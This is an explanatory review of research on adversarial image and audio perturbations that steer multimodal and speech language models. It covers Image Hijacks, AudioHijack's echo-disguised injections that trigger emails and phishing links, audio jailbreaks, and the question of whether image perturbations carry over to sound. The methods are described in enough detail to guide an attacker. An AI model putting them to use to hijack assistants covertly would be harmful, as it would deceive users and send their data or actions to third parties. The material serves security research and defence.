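# Adversarial perturbations from images to sound: can attacks on image inputs steer speech assistants?

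## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how do images and sounds reach a language model?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model fail or produce an output the attacker has chosen. The best-known cases involve image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes and led classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs. Language models now accept pictures and speech as well as text, and some can search the web, send email or operate a device. A perturbation in a picture or a recording can therefore influence the text the model writes and, through that text, the actions that follow. Whether a technique that works on pictures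 also works on sound depends largely on how each enters the model.

### The search for a perturbation

Write x for the original input, d for the change and f for the model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a survey of attacks on models that handle sound and video, start from a limit on the change, ‖d‖ ≤ ε. Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for some measure of size: the largest change to any one pixel or audio sample, for instance, or the energy of the whole change. Within that budget a targeted attack looks for the change that makes the model's loss L on the attacker's target t as small as possible:

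minimise L(f(x + d), t), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

An untargeted attack maximizes the loss on the correct answer and succeeds if the model gives any wrong output.

For a language model, the loss measures how improbable a given text is as the model's reply. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the target reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 6.9, and one with a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights (its internal numbers) to minimise the loss on a fixed set of examples, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to minimise the loss on the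 target reply.

The gradient makes the search practical. For every pixel or audio sample, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes all these rates. The attacker moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats, often for thousands of rounds. Each change is tiny, but they all work to lower the loss, unlike random noise of the same size. Some attacks replace the fixed limit with a penalty in the loss for the size of d, so the attacker learns how large the change is only after the search.

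An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, and having them is called white-box access. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access, for its own experiments, as being able to submit inputs and observe outputs without access to parameters, internal states or gradients. Black-box attackers can still try many variants and keep the ones that bring the output closer to the target, or they can compute a perturbation on an open model and hope it transfers to the closed one. The boundary between the two kinds of access is not firm, since many companies publish their models. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes white-box access for its attack, AudioHijack, on the grounds that many providers release either the model itself or a close variant.

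### From pixels and waveform to vectors

An omni-model is a single model that takes text, images and sound, and often video. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes one built by Alibaba's Qwen team, with enough numbers to trace how a photograph and a ten-second recording reach the language model.

The photograph starts as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. An encoder, the part of the model that turns an image or a sound into vectors (lists of numbers) or tokens for the language model, processes the grid patch by patch. It outputs a series of vectors, each with a row and column position.

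The recording starts as a waveform of 16,000 measurements of the microphone signal per second, or 160,000 numbers in ten seconds. Software first converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The software slides a 25-millisecond window (400 samples) along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The bands follow the mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low frequencies. Ten seconds of sound become a grid of about 1,000 columns and 128 rows. An audio encoder then condenses the grid into 125 vectors, one for each 80 milliseconds.

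| Stage in Qwen3-Omni | Photograph | Ten-second recording |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Pixels with three colour values each | 160,000 samples |
| Before the encoder | Patches of the image | Spectrogram, about 1,000 × 128 |
| Encoder | Vision encoder, about 540 million parameters | Audio encoder, about 650 million parameters |
| Output | Vectors with row and column positions | 125 vectors in order of time |
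| Destination | The language model's input sequence | The same input sequence |

Other makers use nearly the same front end for sound. *OmniVinci* (2025) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describe 16,000 samples a second, 128 bands, a 25-millisecond window and a 10-millisecond step. The models differ a good deal in how much they compress the sound after that. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), one vector covers 160 milliseconds, while HyperCLOVA X uses one vector per second, which would leave ten vectors for the whole recording.

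Image and sound data come together at the input to the language model. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the Qwen team's newest design, small networks called adapters project the outputs of the vision encoder and the audio encoders (including one for the direction and distance of sounds) into the space that the language model uses for its text tokens. *The Alignment Curse* describes the general form, in which n text vectors and m audio vectors of the same length form a single sequence of n + m vectors that one language model processes. The Qwen team first trains each encoder separately while the language model stays frozen, then trains all parts together.

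A gradient on the pixels therefore runs back through the language model and the vision encoder, while a gradient on the waveform runs back through the same language model and the audio encoder. A change to a photograph never passes through the audio encoder. The two paths share only the part of the model after the adapters. Researchers call the representation there shared, but how close a picture and a sound with similar meanings are within it is an empirical question. Some designs do not use separate encoders. *OmniEncoder* (2026), for example, presents a single encoder that takes in sound and image patches together, moment by moment.

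### Cascaded assistants and three ways of feeding sound in

Many voice assistants have no such junction. These cascaded assistants first transcribe speech and then give only the text to a language model. The transcript omits tone of voice and background sounds, among other things, so an attacker has to change its words to reach the language model. In an end-to-end design, an audio-language model takes the sound directly, so a perturbation can influence the reply without corresponding to words.

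A speech model's architecture does not fully determine how it behaves in practice. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared end-to-end speech models with pipelines built on the same underlying language models. Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its matching pipeline, as if it transcribed speech internally before answering, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The models retained information about the manner of speaking but largely failed to use it. The tests used ordinary speech, so they do not show how far a computed perturbation would be processed in the same way.

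Sound can enter an audio-language model as discrete tokens, as continuous features or as a hybrid of both. In the discrete scheme, the encoder compares each of its vectors with a codebook, a fixed list of stored vectors, and passes on only the number of the nearest entry. The language model then handles these numbers much like extra words in its vocabulary. Codebook sizes vary widely. Chen and colleagues count 1,000 audio tokens in SpeechGPT, an early model of this type, and more than 16,300 in two later ones. *Baichuan-Omni-1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an omni-model with discrete audio tokens and a conventional vision encoder, so a single model may handle images and sound differently.

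In the continuous scheme, an adapter passes the encoder's vectors to the language model without rounding them to a codebook, as in the Qwen models above. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) compared the continuous and discrete schemes on tasks from transcription to emotion recognition. Continuous features generally performed better, though the margin depended on the task; the codebook saves space but loses acoustic detail. Kimi-Audio uses a hybrid scheme that combines token embeddings with continuous features. Chen and colleagues ran AudioHijack on 13 models, of which nine were continuous, three discrete and one hybrid.

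The choice matters to an attacker because rounding to the nearest entry blocks the gradient. A slight change to the waveform usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so nothing after that step changes, while a slightly larger one abruptly switches it to another entry. Neither case gives a usable gradient, so attackers have to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation while they compute the perturbation, whereas with continuous features they can compute the gradient directly back to the waveform.

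### Who the attacker is, and what the user may hear

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material the model processes for its user. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a blog post, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", that people keep confusing the two terms. He writes elsewhere that injection worries him more in software agents, which take in content from outside. Chen and colleagues class jailbreaks as a direct form of prompt injection and reserve "indirect" for the third-party case. The NIST taxonomy also separates direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection. Because usage still varies, it is safer to distinguish attacks by whether the attacker is the user or a third party.

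In a home or a car, the attacker is usually a third party, since a resident who wants the door unlocked can ask the assistant directly. The attacker may have supplied a song, a video or one side of a phone call. They control that sound but don't know or control what the user says to the assistant, so the perturbation has to work regardless of what the user says. The resulting reply may also break no safety rule, because an action such as sending an email is permissible unless it is done at a stranger's request.

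Above all, the user is present and must not notice. The attacker hides the perturbation in a host recording, meaning harmless speech, music or noise, and researchers commonly describe how well it is hidden by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the recording ÷ power of the perturbation)

Every 10 decibels multiply the ratio of the recording's power to the perturbation's power by ten. When Chen and colleagues only capped the change to each audio sample, their altered speech measured 9.87 decibels, a power ratio of about 9.7 (10 to the power of 0.987). The perturbation therefore had roughly a tenth of the recording's power and, since power is proportional to the square of amplitude, nearly a third of its amplitude, which is easy to hear. With perturbations shaped like the echo of a room, they reached 29.27 decibels, a power ratio of about 845. But they measured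 this second figure against a copy of the speech that already had echo in it, so the added echo did not count as noise and the two figures are not quite comparable.

The ratio is only a rough guide to what people notice. It averages over the whole recording, so a perturbation that is inaudible under loud music may be audible in a pause. It also gives no extra weight to the frequencies at which the ear is most sensitive.

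### What counts as success

The strictest measure counts an attack as successful only if the target text appears in the output word for word. A second measure counts whether the model did what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues report both, and the two can differ widely. One of their perturbations was designed to make Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI, look up the user's calendar and email the entries. The target text appeared in 89% of trials, but the model carried out the whole sequence in only 59%, mainly because it often stopped for the user's confirmation before sending the email. Occasionally the second measure is higher. On Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model, one web-search target appeared verbatim in 89% of trials, and the model carried out the search in 91%.

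Jailbreak papers mostly count harmful answers, so their results depend on how harm is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight text-based attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when another language model graded the replies for specific and convincing content. They read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. They point out that disagreement between two judges does not by itself show which one is wrong, but these replies leave little doubt that checking for refusal phrases overstated the attack's success.

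The number of attempts matters just as much. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 100 times each without any attack. Every request succeeded at least once when graded by keywords, and half did under the stricter grading. An attacker who can replay a sound many times is therefore more likely to succeed than one who has a single chance while the user is in the room.

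Results also vary with an attack's own settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should publish the spread of results across settings, because papers often test a rival attack in only one configuration.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of two rates is sound only if the quantities behind them are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not make this comparison valid. Comparisons of audio attacks can have the same flaw. Suppose a white-box attack on an audio file succeeds in 90% of trials and a black-box attack through a loudspeaker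 succeeds in 40%. The 50-point difference would not show which attack is better, because the trials differ in the use of a loudspeaker, the attacker's access to the model and quite possibly the definition of success.

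## Does the method that worked on images also work on sound?

### What perturbed images could do

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) was an early and thorough demonstration that a perturbed image can steer a language model. The attacks used white-box access to LLaVA, an open vision-language model (a language model that takes pictures along with text). LLaVA's underlying language model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, had already gone through safety training.

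Their method, Behaviour Matching, begins with a rule B that gives a target reply B(c) for every context c, the context being whatever the user types alongside the picture. The search then looks for a single picture x that keeps the output of the model M close to those targets over a whole set of contexts C:

minimise Σ L(M(x, c), B(c)), summed over all c in C

At each step the model receives the correct beginning of the target reply and predicts the next token, a method called teacher forcing. A wrong prediction early in the reply therefore doesn't affect the training signal for later tokens. The sum over contexts matters more for an outside attacker, who doesn't know what the user will type. Bailey and colleagues took their contexts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. For attacks that must work with any request, they tested the finished image on 1,000 instructions not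 used in the search.

Bailey and colleagues tried attacks with four goals. In the simplest, the model had to answer every request with one fixed sentence advertising a malicious website, and only an exact match counted. In a harder one, it had to repeat the user's words inside a correctly formed command that would email them to the attacker. For the jailbreak, the target replies began by agreeing to a harmful request, and they graded the answers to 100 such requests by hand. In the false-belief attack, the model had to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

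The false belief needed an extension, Prompt Matching, because nobody wants to write out thousands of replies consistent with a Roman Eiffel Tower. A single instruction p, placed before the user's question, produces such replies at once. Bailey and colleagues therefore let the model supply its own targets. They showed it an ordinary picture I together with the instruction, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token, and searched for a picture that would produce the same probabilities without the instruction:

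M(x, c) ≈ M(I, p + c)

They matched probabilities instead of finished text because the instruction leaves most answers unchanged. For example, Washington is the capital of the United States wherever the tower stands, so the text of that answer can't guide the search, but small shifts in the probabilities can.

| Largest change per pixel | Fixed sentence | Leaked user text | Jailbreak | False belief |
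|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Between 2/255 and 4/255, three of the attacks go from useless to reliable. Bailey and colleagues report at least 80% success on all four goals, but the false-belief attack reaches that level only with no limit on the change. It was tested on 20 questions, so its 5% success rate at 8/255 represents a single answer. The jailbreak succeeds less often when the limit is removed. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the search then matched the target's agreeable opening so exactly that the model stopped there without answering the request.

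When the perturbation was confined to a square patch that always stayed in the same position, a patch covering 7% of the picture produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time. When the position varied randomly, the patch had to cover 51% of the picture to reach 98%, and at that size the attack that leaks the user's text failed completely.

A search for adversarial text on the same model did much worse on two of the goals. It got the model to produce the fixed sentence in 13.5% of cases and never got it to leak the user's text, though the jailbreak worked in 82% of cases. Text consists of separate tokens, so a gradient step rarely lands on a valid one. Pixel values and audio samples can both change by any small amount, which was a good reason to expect the same search to work on sound.

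### A first attempt on both

Two months before *Image Hijacks*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used the same search on both images and sound in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. The objective is the loss on a target text, and only the encoder differs between a picture and a recording. In their attack, a third party sends the user a picture or sound clip and waits for the user to ask a chatbot about it.

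The attacker can aim for a particular first reply, such as a message urging the user to visit a website. Alternatively, the first reply can contain an instruction. A chatbot processes its earlier replies again at each turn, so it may follow that instruction for the rest of the conversation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this second method dialog poisoning.

The test on sound consisted of only two recordings, both for PandaGPT, an open model that accepts six kinds of input. One made the chatbot print a phishing message, and the other made it bring up Italy in its answers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented these as proofs of concept. They reported no success rates, set no limit on the size of the perturbation and did not try to hide it. In dialog poisoning, the instruction also appears in the chatbot's first reply, where the user can read it. The examples show that gradients passed back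 through an audio encoder can be used to make a recording that controls a reply, but they leave open how often this works and how quiet the perturbation can be.

They also tried two simpler methods, and both failed. Speaking the command over the recording, or writing it across the picture, had no effect on these models. Searching for an input whose vectors resemble those of the written command didn't work either. They attribute this to the modality gap, meaning that encoders for different kinds of input tend to place their vectors in separate regions even when the meanings agree. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole recording into one vector, the same size as its language model uses for a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence. Bailey and colleagues informally tried the vector approach on images, also without success.

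### What changes when the input is sound

An attacker can alter a similar number of values in a recording as in an image. A 15-second recording holds 240,000 samples, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size implied by the patch percentages in *Image Hijacks*, holds about 150,000 values. The difficulties with sound come from how models and people process it.

LLaVA passes its image vectors to the language model without rounding them to a codebook, so the image attacks could compute gradients all the way back to the input. Some audio-language models do round their audio vectors, which blocks the gradient, so an attack meant for audio-language models in general has to work around that step.

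Sound also arrives over time, whereas a model receives a picture all at once. An assistant that starts listening halfway through a song receives only part of a perturbation, at an offset the attacker did not choose. The closest equivalent among the image results is the moving patch, for which the attacker needed about seven times as much of the picture. The user may also speak before, during or after the perturbed sound, so the language model has to respond to both the recording and an instruction the attacker has never heard.

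In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) argue that audio attacks deserve separate study partly because people tolerate different changes in sounds and in pictures. They report that listeners cannot hear the added noise when no sample changes by more than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.05% of the full range. The smallest perturbation budget that worked in *Image Hijacks* was 4/255, or 1.6% of a pixel's range, which is about 30 times as large. Even so, Bailey and colleagues describe their perturbations as barely perceptible. Both judgements are rough, and whether a change is audible also depends on the loudness of the host recording and on the loudspeaker. Still, an attacker who applied an image budget to a waveform would produce an obvious hiss.

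Listeners pay little attention to the echoes that every room adds to speech and music, even though these echoes alter nearly every sample of the waveform by far more than 0.05%. A limit on each sample therefore rules out many changes that people would accept, and an attacker does better to look for perturbations that resemble the effects of a room.

### How AudioHijack adapts the search

AudioHijack, the attack by Chen and colleagues, addresses the codebook, the unknown user instructions and the need to make the perturbation hard for people to hear. They tested it on far more models than earlier researchers had. The attack does not account for the unknown starting moment. The model receives the perturbed recording as a complete file, and the search averages only over different user instructions.

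Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues target the model's output. Their perturbation makes the reply more likely to open with text the attacker chose, such as an agreement to carry out an action. The language model continues from what it has already written, so it tends to proceed as if the user had asked for that action. This works even on models that don't follow spoken instructions, because the perturbation does not have to sound like an instruction.

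**Getting a gradient through the codebook.** For each vector from the audio encoder, the attack measures the distance d to every codebook entry, adds a random number g to each result, and converts the totals into weights:

w_k = exp((g_k − d_k) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_j exp((g_j − d_j) ÷ τ)

Entries close to the vector get large weights and distant ones get small weights, with the temperature τ controlling how evenly the weights spread. In the forward pass, the language model still receives a single entry, as it would in normal use. In the backward pass, the gradient runs through the smooth weights, so a slight change in the waveform, which shifts all the distances slightly, now registers as a slight change in the loss. This technique is called Gumbel-softmax sampling. A cruder and more common method copies the gradient unchanged across the rounding step. Chen and colleagues could not use it because the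 encoder's vectors and the language model's token vectors have different lengths.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will write or say, so the search minimises the average loss over many contexts, as in Behaviour Matching. Here the contexts are 100 written or spoken instructions, and the test uses 100 others. On Voxtral-Mini, Chen and colleagues found that a perturbation optimised with one written and one spoken instruction produced the intended behaviour in only 18% to 65% of trials with unseen instructions, depending on the behaviour. Training on many instructions kept the rate above 77%, and training on only 20 kept it above 64% for every behaviour.

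**Steering attention.** When a language model writes a token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, and these attention weights determine how much each one contributes. They add up to one, so the recording and the user's instruction compete for them. Chen and colleagues noticed that failed attacks went together with attention shifting to the user's instruction. They added a penalty to the loss:

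penalty = max(κ − W, 0)

W is the share of attention that goes from the target reply to the recording, averaged everywhere the model computes attention. The penalty pushes W up to a floor, κ, and is zero once W reaches it. The penalty raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points when the search used a single context, but by only 1 to 14 points when it used many contexts. The varied training instructions therefore seem to account for most of the generalisation, though the attention penalty also helps.

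AudioHijack disguises its perturbation as echo. An echo is a delayed, weaker copy of a sound, and a room's impulse response is the pattern of delays and strengths in the echoes that follow a single sharp click. Applying that pattern to every moment of an echo-free recording, an operation called convolution, makes the recording sound as if it were played in that room. AudioHijack cuts the host recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and gives each frame its own short pattern of echoes. All the patterns start from the impulse response of a real room. The search then adjusts them to lower the loss, while a penalty keeps the result close to the same recording with ordinary echo. The attack also smooths the joins between frames and restores the original loudness.

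An ordinary additive perturbation tends to spread energy over many frequencies, including high ones where the host recording has little, and people hear it as electronic noise. The echo patterns only reshape sound that is already present. The PESQ formula predicts how listeners would rate speech, on a scale that ends at about 4.5. Perturbed speech scored 1.18 with a cap on the change to each sample, 2.23 with a penalty on the total change, and 3.16 with echo. Music hid the echo best by signal-to-noise ratio, although the reference for that measure already contained echo. All of these scores are computed. Chen and colleagues state that they used no human subjects in any of their experiments, so nobody has yet tested whether a listener in the room would notice.

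### Success across 13 models, and where it falls off

For the main test, Chen and colleagues chose ten target texts covering five kinds of misbehaviour that need no tools: claiming to hear nothing, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, and taking on a strange persona. They tried each text on 13 models with 100 unseen instructions, for a total of 13,000 trials. Each combination of model and target text uses one host recording, so the trials used about 130 separately optimised sounds.

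Averaged over the models, the target text appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, and the intended behaviour followed in 84% to 94%. The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from a further test on three models that can use tools, where 96% is the rate for a web search and 79% is the rate for a calendar look-up followed by an email. The models downloaded a file in 93% of trials on average when the target text was a ready-made command in the format that software expects, compared with 84% when it was an ordinary sentence in which the model agreed to do so.

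The attack succeeded at similar rates on twelve of the models. SpeechGPT was the exception, with the target text appearing in only 23% to 57% of trials and the intended behaviour in 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small codebook, which gives the search few ways to influence the language model. The explanation fits the results for the other two models with discrete tokens, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which have codebooks more than 16 times as large and were not comparably resistant. Rounding audio to discrete tokens is therefore a weak obstacle once the attacker can estimate gradients through it. But SpeechGPT is also older and differs from the other two in several ways, and nobody has varied the size of the codebook while holding everything else constant. A developer who adopted a small codebook for safety would also lose acoustic detail.

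Falsehoods were somewhat harder to plant in VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, which sometimes corrected the false statement later in the conversation. The whole approach has this limit because the perturbation controls only the opening of the reply, and the rest depends on how the model tends to continue.

The attack also needs a long enough host recording. On Voxtral-Mini, success was at least 75% for every behaviour with a ten-second recording, but fell as low as 63% with a 7.5-second one. A sound as short as a notification chime would be a poor host, at least for this version of the attack.

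The attack succeeds less often on longer recordings. Chen and colleagues perturbed 15 seconds of business calls lasting between one and ten minutes, aiming to make Gemma-3n, the smallest of their models, claim that it could not hear the audio. This worked in 97% of trials with one-minute clips, 76% with five-minute clips and 58% with ten-minute clips. In a longer clip, the model's attention is split among more audio tokens, so less of it reaches the perturbed part. Perturbing 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip, or 5% of it, raised the success rate to 89%. Computing time on two graphics processors rose from 32 minutes for the shortest clips to 107 for the longest, so length makes the attack slower but does not rule it out. The experiment covers only one model and one fairly simple behaviour, and the success rate might well fall further for a two-step action.

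All these figures are for sound files fed directly to the model, not played through a loudspeaker in a room, and for models whose weights the attacker has. Chen and colleagues also tried their recordings on commercial voice agents, where the attacks succeeded less often on average, and they tested several defences.

### Jailbreaks through sound

In three further studies the sound serves as a jailbreak, so the attacker usually has less reason to hide anything.

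Gupta and colleagues took their method from an earlier jailbreak that used images. With white-box access to SALMONN-7B, they adjusted a recording until the model became likely to produce any of 66 insulting sentences, then played it to the model alongside written requests it would normally refuse. The best recordings succeeded on 65% of requests for the kind of hate speech they were optimized to produce, and they also worked on some requests about violence and crime. The model still answered simple logic questions correctly, so the perturbation had not just broken it.

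The best result with an inaudible perturbation was 55%, but average success across the recordings with a limit on each sample was only 17.7%, compared with 8% for unoptimised random noise. Gupta and colleagues found that tighter limits did not tend to weaken the attack, whereas *Image Hijacks* reported a sharp threshold. A likely reason for the difference is that an insulting reply can take many forms, while the fixed sentence in *Image Hijacks* had to match exactly.

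Gupta and colleagues also logged the transcript produced during the search by Whisper, the speech recognition model inside SALMONN. When they set no limit on the perturbation, the transcript of a piece of music gradually became first-person abuse, although a human listener would hear no such words. The attack had worked by encoding speech in the music, whereas image jailbreaks, they note, do not typically contain text. With tight limits, the transcript stayed the same as for the original recording, but the attack still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests, so encoding speech is only one way the attack can work.

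One of their experiments is relevant to the problem of unknown surroundings. They optimised a one-second burst of noise in front of four recordings, then placed it before a fifth that they had not used in the optimisation. They held out each of the five recordings in turn, and the average success rate was 28%. The burst always came at the beginning, though, so the attacker still controlled the timing.

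*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents WhisperInject, a two-stage white-box attack that uses the model's own harmful answer as its target. A harmful reply written by the attacker may be worded in a way the model would hardly ever use, which makes it harder to find a perturbation that produces it. The first stage perturbs the spectrogram, samples several answers from the model, has another language model score them for harmfulness, and uses the scores to adjust the perturbation towards more harmful answers. Once the model has produced a sufficiently harmful answer, the second stage perturbs a harmless spoken question about the weather to make the model give that answer.

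Dingeto and colleagues tested five models, including versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma-3n, and reported average success rates of 60% to 78%. Individual averages range from 46% to 81%, depending on the set of harmful requests and which of three automatic judges graded the replies. One of the two sets contained only 23 requests.

Dingeto and colleagues' claim that the perturbation is subtle deserves some doubt. Their perturbation budget was 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 200 times (46 decibels above) the level that Gupta and colleagues found inaudible. All six listeners confirmed that the recordings sounded like the question about the weather, but they were asked nothing else, and people can follow a sentence through a lot of noise. A bystander would probably understand the question but also hear that something was wrong with the recording.

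In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) return to matching the vectors of a written instruction, an idea that had failed two years earlier. Their attack starts with an image or sound of pure noise and changes it until the vectors it sends into the language model lie close to the token vectors of a harmful request. Because the attack never computes the language model's reply, the attacker needs only the encoder, the adapter and the table of token vectors. Geng and colleagues call this level of access grey-box, since it falls between white-box and black-box.

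The modality gap did not stop them, and their tests suggest why. On a small version of LLaVA, the attack succeeded 1.6% of the time when the search minimised the straight-line distance between vectors, 2.6% when it minimised the angle between them, and 33.2% when it minimised both. Their goal was also easier, because they had no host recording or picture to preserve and a jailbreak only has to convey the gist of a request. LLaVA turns a picture into 576 vectors, far more than the dozen or so tokens in a typical request, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues had only one vector to work with in PandaGPT. How much the modality gap hinders an attack thus seems to depend on the model and on what the attacker wants to preserve.

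| Attack | Access | Design | Models tested on sound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am bad" (Gupta and colleagues) | White-box | Make insulting replies likely, then add a written harmful request | SALMONN-7B | Up to 65%; up to 55% with an inaudible perturbation |
| WhisperInject (Dingeto and colleagues) | White-box | Find a harmful reply in the model's own words, then trigger it from a harmless spoken question | Five | 46–81% on average, by request set and judge |
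| Con Instruction (Geng and colleagues) | Grey-box | Shape noise until its vectors resemble those of a written request | Qwen-Audio | 61–64% alone, 76–78% with added text; best of five replies |

The percentages in the table come from different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so they do not rank the attacks. *Con Instruction*, however, comes close to a controlled comparison between images and sound. Geng and colleagues used the same procedure, requests and judge on two chat models from the same developer, Qwen-VL for pictures and Qwen-Audio for sound. Without any added text, the attack succeeded on 59% to 60% of requests through pictures and 61% to 64% through sound. With the most effective added text, it succeeded on 75% to 76% through pictures and 76% to 78% through sound. Among the picture models, success without text ranged from 28% to 74% on one of the two request sets, so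 the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between picture and sound. A single audio model is weak evidence for a general rule, but AudioHijack's results on 13 models also support one.

In all of these experiments, the attacker computed the sound from scratch, using gradients that ran back through the target model's own audio encoder. Geng and colleagues started from new noise rather than converting their noisy pictures into noisy recordings. The method carries over from images to sound, but none of these results gives a reason to think that a perturbation computed for a picture would have any effect if converted to sound.

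## Can a perturbation made for an image work when it is delivered as sound?

### Four claims under one name

Researchers use the term "cross-modal" for several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, groups attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image or recording with attacks that target a vector space shared by images and audio. In *SoundBreak* (2026), the attacker perturbs only a video's soundtrack, which disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole clip. None of these attacks takes a perturbation made for an image and plays it as sound.

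The claim that image attacks carry over to sound can mean at least four things, which differ in how much work the attacker has to repeat.

| Claim | What carries over from the picture | What the attacker still computes on sound |
|---|---|---|
| Same perturbation | The computed numbers themselves | Nothing |
| Same target | A point in a shared representation | A new perturbation that leads to that point |
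| Same method | The search procedure | A new perturbation, and often a new target |
| Same weakness | Knowledge of how the model can go wrong | Possibly a quite different attack |

An attack computed separately for sound is evidence only that the same method works on both images and sound. A model can also be vulnerable to both kinds of input, but to different degrees. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares misleading on-screen text with misleading speech, both aimed at the same wrong answers. On questions about the picture, the text misled Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in 50% of cases and the speech in 24%. Even on questions about the sound, the text misled it more often (46% versus 35%). These attacks used words that anyone could read or hear, so they were not perturbations in the sense used here.

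### Copying the numbers across

A perturbation of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. After rescaling, they fit in a ten-second recording, which has 160,000 samples at 16 kHz, with about 0.6 seconds left over. The attacker has to choose an order for the numbers, and no order preserves the picture's two-dimensional layout. For example, reading one colour row by row puts vertical neighbours 224 samples apart, which turns a vertical stripe into a buzz at about 71 cycles per second.

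The effect on the model depends on the gradient g of the loss with respect to the audio samples. For a small perturbation d, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢ × dᵢ, summed over all n samples

A simplified model gives a sense of scale, though only as an illustration. It assumes that the loss responds linearly, that the n = 160,000 entries of g are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the perturbation moves every sample up or down by ε.

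An attacker who knows g picks each sign so that every term pushes the loss the right way. The average size of a draw from this distribution is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the total is

aligned perturbation: 0.8 × n × ε × σ

Signs taken from a picture have no relation to g. About half the terms push the loss up and half push it down, and they nearly cancel. The total is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

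unrelated perturbation: √n × ε × σ

Dividing one by the other gives 0.8 × √n = 0.8 × 400 = 320. The aligned perturbation moves the loss about 320 times as far as an unrelated one typically does, and the unrelated one moves it in the wrong direction half the time. Only about one unrelated perturbation in 1,400 would achieve even a hundredth of the aligned effect. To make up the difference by volume, the attacker would have to raise the perturbation by 50 decibels, and everyone in the room would hear it.

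Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a closely related result for two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal vectors differ by a random rotation. A perturbation optimised on the first network's vectors has zero effect on the second on average, and the typical size of that effect is 1/√H of its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%.

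The assumption most open to doubt is that the gradients are unrelated. If the picture's gradient and the recording's gradient, matched number by number, had a correlation of ρ, the copied perturbation would achieve a fraction ρ of the full effect. A correlation of 0.1 would yield a tenth of the full effect, which is 32 times what an unrelated perturbation typically achieves. But there is no evident reason to expect any correlation, because nothing in training links a pixel to the audio sample that receives its number.

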